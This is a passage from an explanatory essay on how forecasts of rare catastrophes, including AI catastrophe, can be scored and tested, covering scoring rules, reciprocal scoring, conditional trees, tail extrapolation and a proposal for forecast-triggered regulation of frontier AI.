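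The reasoning is that G's habit matters on only one question in a hundred, and costs her very little there. If ε is the lowest probability she will give, her average loss over all questions is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number needed is of the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With ε at 0.01, those are a hundred million and a trillion. (These are orders of magnitude. Filling in the constants gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion.)

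Most of that burden comes from giving F and G different questions. One of them may get an easier set or luckier outcomes, and this noise hides G's small loss. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so that noise disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor did not work out this case, so the figures that follow are new calculations from their assumptions.

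On a question whose true probability *p* is below ε, G's expected logarithmic score is worse than F's by about

p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to ε, this comes to ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the gap between their scores is also about ε/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the expected total gap must be 1.645 times its standard deviation. The square of 1.645 is 2.7, so the number of questions is

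N ≈ 2.7 × (ε/4) ÷ (ε/4)² = 10.8/ε ≈ 1,100

That number applies if every question has a true probability below 1%. If only one question in a hundred does, F and G need a hundred times as many questions. The same method gives the Brier figures.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, any probability (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
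| Same for both, any probability | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same for both, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The Brier score loses its enormous disadvantage because it shrinks the luck on these questions along with the penalty.

A simpler test, which needs no second forecaster, is to collect the questions on which someone said 1% and count how many of the events happened. If 1% is right and the questions are independent, the chance that none of 300 events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Seeing none happen would therefore favor a forecast of one in a million over 1% by about 20 to 1. This calculation, which is also new, shows that Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable", though they are right that an overall score can hide it.

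It is hard to find 300 independent questions. If they came in 50 groups of six, and the events in each group either all happened or all didn't, correct forecasts of 1% would still leave a 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, chance of no events. A record with no events would then be almost no evidence that the forecasts were too high. Lower forecasts require more questions to test. It takes about 3,000 without an event to count against a forecast of 0.1%, and 3 million to count against one in a million. The tournament's 38 questions were too few to show that anyone's forecasts were too high. Even if someone had correctly given 1% on every question, there would have been a 68% chance that none of the events happened.

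People like G do seem to exist. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 100%. This bias can remain even after many people's forecasts are averaged. It may be partly because an estimate for a nearly impossible event has far more room to be too high than too low. The Forecasting Research Institute adds in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them about it, as happens in a survey about extinction.

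Suppose a forecaster's record on coups, epidemics and bank failures shows that she gives 1% as her estimate far too often. This is a reason to discount her 1% for AI catastrophe if it came from the same habit, but her record is little evidence either way if she based the estimate on a view about how AI systems behave. A forecaster with a perfect record on rare events could also have the wrong view of AI.

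Waiting also cannot make up for the lack of repeated cases. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group's median chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If each group spread its risk evenly over the period, ten years without a catastrophe would raise the odds that the sceptics were right by only about 3%. A catastrophe would shift the odds decisively towards the concerned group, but too late for the evidence to be useful.

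### The penalty for saying zero

Underestimating a rare event is much easier to detect, provided the event happens. If a forecaster gave it a probability of zero, good forecasts on other questions can make up for her Brier score but not for her logarithmic score, which is infinite. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also recommend the logarithmic score for this reason.

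A forecast of one in a million also receives a penalty of 13.8 if the event happens, compared with 4.6 for a forecast of 1%. Each time an event doesn't happen, the 1% forecast scores worse by only 0.01, so it takes about 900 such questions to make up for one event that does. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range.

That goes too far. Suppose Ben thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%. Under a logarithmic score, where lower is better, he expects 0.346 if he reports 0.1%, 0.199 if he reports his mean of 5%, and 0.215 if he reports 9.9%, so he should report the mean. Reporting the low end worsens his expected score much more than reporting the high end, but going above the mean still worsens it. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, though, the mean can lie close to the top, so the practical advice is often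 close to right.

Some people would score forecasts with a formula that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, because missing a real catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock disagree. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to account for the unequal stakes afterwards. They argue that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts.

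### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Organisers can give forecasters feedback before 2100 by grading them on something already known, such as what other good forecasters think. In reciprocal scoring, they divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets.

Rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts may encourage lazy guessing. If everyone expects everyone else to say that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, they can all say zero and collect the prize. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows that careful work becomes the best strategy under certain conditions. Participants must know that at least one of them always makes a serious effort, the prize must be worth the effort, and they must expect careful people to arrive at the same answer.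 In the paper's more general model, each person's research also gives an unbiased signal of the truth, so the best guess about other people's forecasts is the best guess about the world.

In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate on their central forecasts, and both beat the third. When the researchers graded the full range of values people gave, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

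A second study shows that proven forecasters can agree closely and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and both teams were far too low. Their pooled median was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September.

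A good reciprocal score is therefore evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe only if careful forecasters do not share a bias. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, scores best by reporting 1%. Karger and colleagues answer that when teams are large, evidence known to only one team is rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But this addresses only missing facts, and disputes about AI catastrophe are mostly about how to interpret facts that both sides know. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the medians from 2022 are now public, so future forecasters may start from them. Estimates could then converge even if forecasters had learned nothing new about the risk.

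In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar reports that this skill correlates with short-range accuracy, but it is unclear whether it also correlates with long-range accuracy. The pattern may also arise because most people gave low estimates. Someone with an unusual view who assumes that others think as she does will be bad at guessing the median, whether or not she is right about the risk.

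### Questions that come due sooner

A conditional tree connects a distant catastrophe to events that will or won't happen within a few years. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will cause a certain kind of serious incident by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the incident happens and 5% if it doesn't, so her estimate today is 20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 10%. In 2030 other people can check whether the incident happened and whether she changed her estimate to 30% or 5% as promised.

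Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock judge a question by how much forecasts of the catastrophe would differ between a yes and a no, relative to how much forecasters would still disagree once they knew the answer. If the average estimate would be 20% after a yes and 5% after a no, and individual estimates typically differ from each average by 5 points, the ratio is 15 divided by 5, or 3. The ratio should be close to zero for a question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series.

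In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built such questions for human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then said how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate. The researchers expressed the expected value of each answer as a percentage of the maximum possible.

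The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. The next best scored 3.6%. It was about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. A popular question from existing forecasting sites, about when machines will match human intelligence, scored 0.14%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. These figures are rough because they rest on difficult and sometimes hurried judgements by only eight people, but even the best questions left most of the uncertainty in place.

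The method assumes that the links in the tree are right. In the example above, events can test the 20% but not the 30% or the 5%. Someone else could give the incident the same 20% chance but think it would make catastrophe less likely, because it would frighten governments into acting. Both forecasters would get the same score in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues plan to find out whether forecasters update as they said they would, which would test their consistency more than their accuracy.

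Testing forecasts for consistency is useful because inconsistent probabilities can't all be right, but consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes 3,000 consistency checks for forecasts that resolve in 2028. Anyone can run these checks without waiting for the outcomes. The researchers also built a system that adjusts a language model's forecasts until related answers fit together. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate.

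### From smaller harms to larger ones

A forecaster could instead build a record by forecasting AI accidents, frauds and cyberattacks, which happen often enough to count. This record is evidence about catastrophe if the same process produces small and large harms.

Suppose AI incidents that kill at least ten people happen 100 times a year, those that kill at least 100 happen ten times, and those that kill at least 1,000 happen once. If incidents keep getting ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one that kills at least a billion people happens on average once in a million years. But perhaps the largest incidents spread through connected systems, so that beyond 1,000 deaths each tenfold increase makes them only three times rarer. Then one that kills at least a billion happens on average once in 729 years, which is about 1,400 times more often. A forecaster who assumed the first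 pattern and one who assumed the second would have the same excellent record on incidents with up to 1,000 deaths.

Researchers have found this problem in a much milder setting. One proposed method scores how close an AI system comes to failing on each test input, then extrapolates from the highest scores to the worst failures in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested it on real users' toxic prompts, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the chance of failure for all eleven language models. In theory, the forecast can also be badly wrong whenever real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the general tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

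A better scoring formula would not solve this problem. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proved that some features of a distribution's tail, its extreme end, have no strictly proper scoring formula. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that in practice two forecasts can have nearly the same expected score but very different tails.

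### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving forecasts legal force. An outside agency would run several AI "evaluators" with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if current plans went ahead. Development would pause if the forecast chance was high enough and resume after a sustained fall.

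Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 for general use before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

Such an event is too rare to test anyone's calibration, so the evaluators would also forecast release dates, test scores, security incidents short of disaster and how well AI systems persuade people to do costly things. Abaluck says the evaluators' skill at these forecasts needs to be checked before anyone relies on them. This assumes that an evaluator who is well calibrated on frequent events, and has inside information, will also be well calibrated on disasters. But an evaluator could predict release dates accurately without knowing how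 often a terrorist with a capable model would succeed.

The trigger also limits which forecasts can be scored. If a forecast is high enough to stop a release, nobody can score it, because the release it was conditional on never happens. The most alarming forecasts, which matter most to the regulator, would be the least likely to be tested.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead people about what to do. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when an epidemic is bad. Forecast deaths could therefore be higher with a mandate than without one, even if masks save lives. Abaluck accepts that a regulator would ideally know how each response would change the risk, and offers his forecasts as a sign that some action is needed.

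In June 2026, he judged that proven human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and wanted to use both. The parity result announced the following month would, if it holds, weaken that reason for keeping humans involved. Good Judgment disputes it and says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though that sample is small. The comparison covers ordinary questions, so even parity would not test whether the accuracy of either group carries over to forecasts of catastrophe.

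### How much should the misses on AI progress count?

The clearest pattern in the graded forecasts is that people underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. They may underestimate the danger too, but this pattern alone doesn't show that they do.

The correction for Carlsmith's first step is small. The superforecasters who reviewed his report gave that step 80%, and raising it to 100% while changing nothing else would lift their overall estimate from 1% to 1.25%. Their probabilities for the last three steps multiply to 0.5%, while Carlsmith's multiply to 24.7%, about 49 times as much.

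Faster progress can still affect the later steps by leaving less time to prepare. The LEAP experts gave much higher estimates of catastrophe if progress is rapid, so forecasters who share that view should raise their overall estimates as rapid progress becomes more likely. This revision follows from their own reasoning and doesn't require them to adopt someone else's forecast.

A better argument for shifting some trust between the groups starts from the sceptics' general expectation that the world changes slowly. It supports both their forecasts of progress and their doubts about catastrophe, so its failure on AI progress should weaken the case for both. But the same expectation did well on hydrogen and carbon capture, where the specialists were less accurate.

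The experts gave the four AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One underlying surprise probably explains all four, so this rough calculation treats them as a single test. Someone who began by trusting the two groups equally would then give the experts about 72% of the weight. Applying these weights to the experts' extinction estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would raise her own estimate from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even this increase is generous to the experts, because it assumes that whoever was right about the speed of AI is equally likely to be right about whether people can control it.
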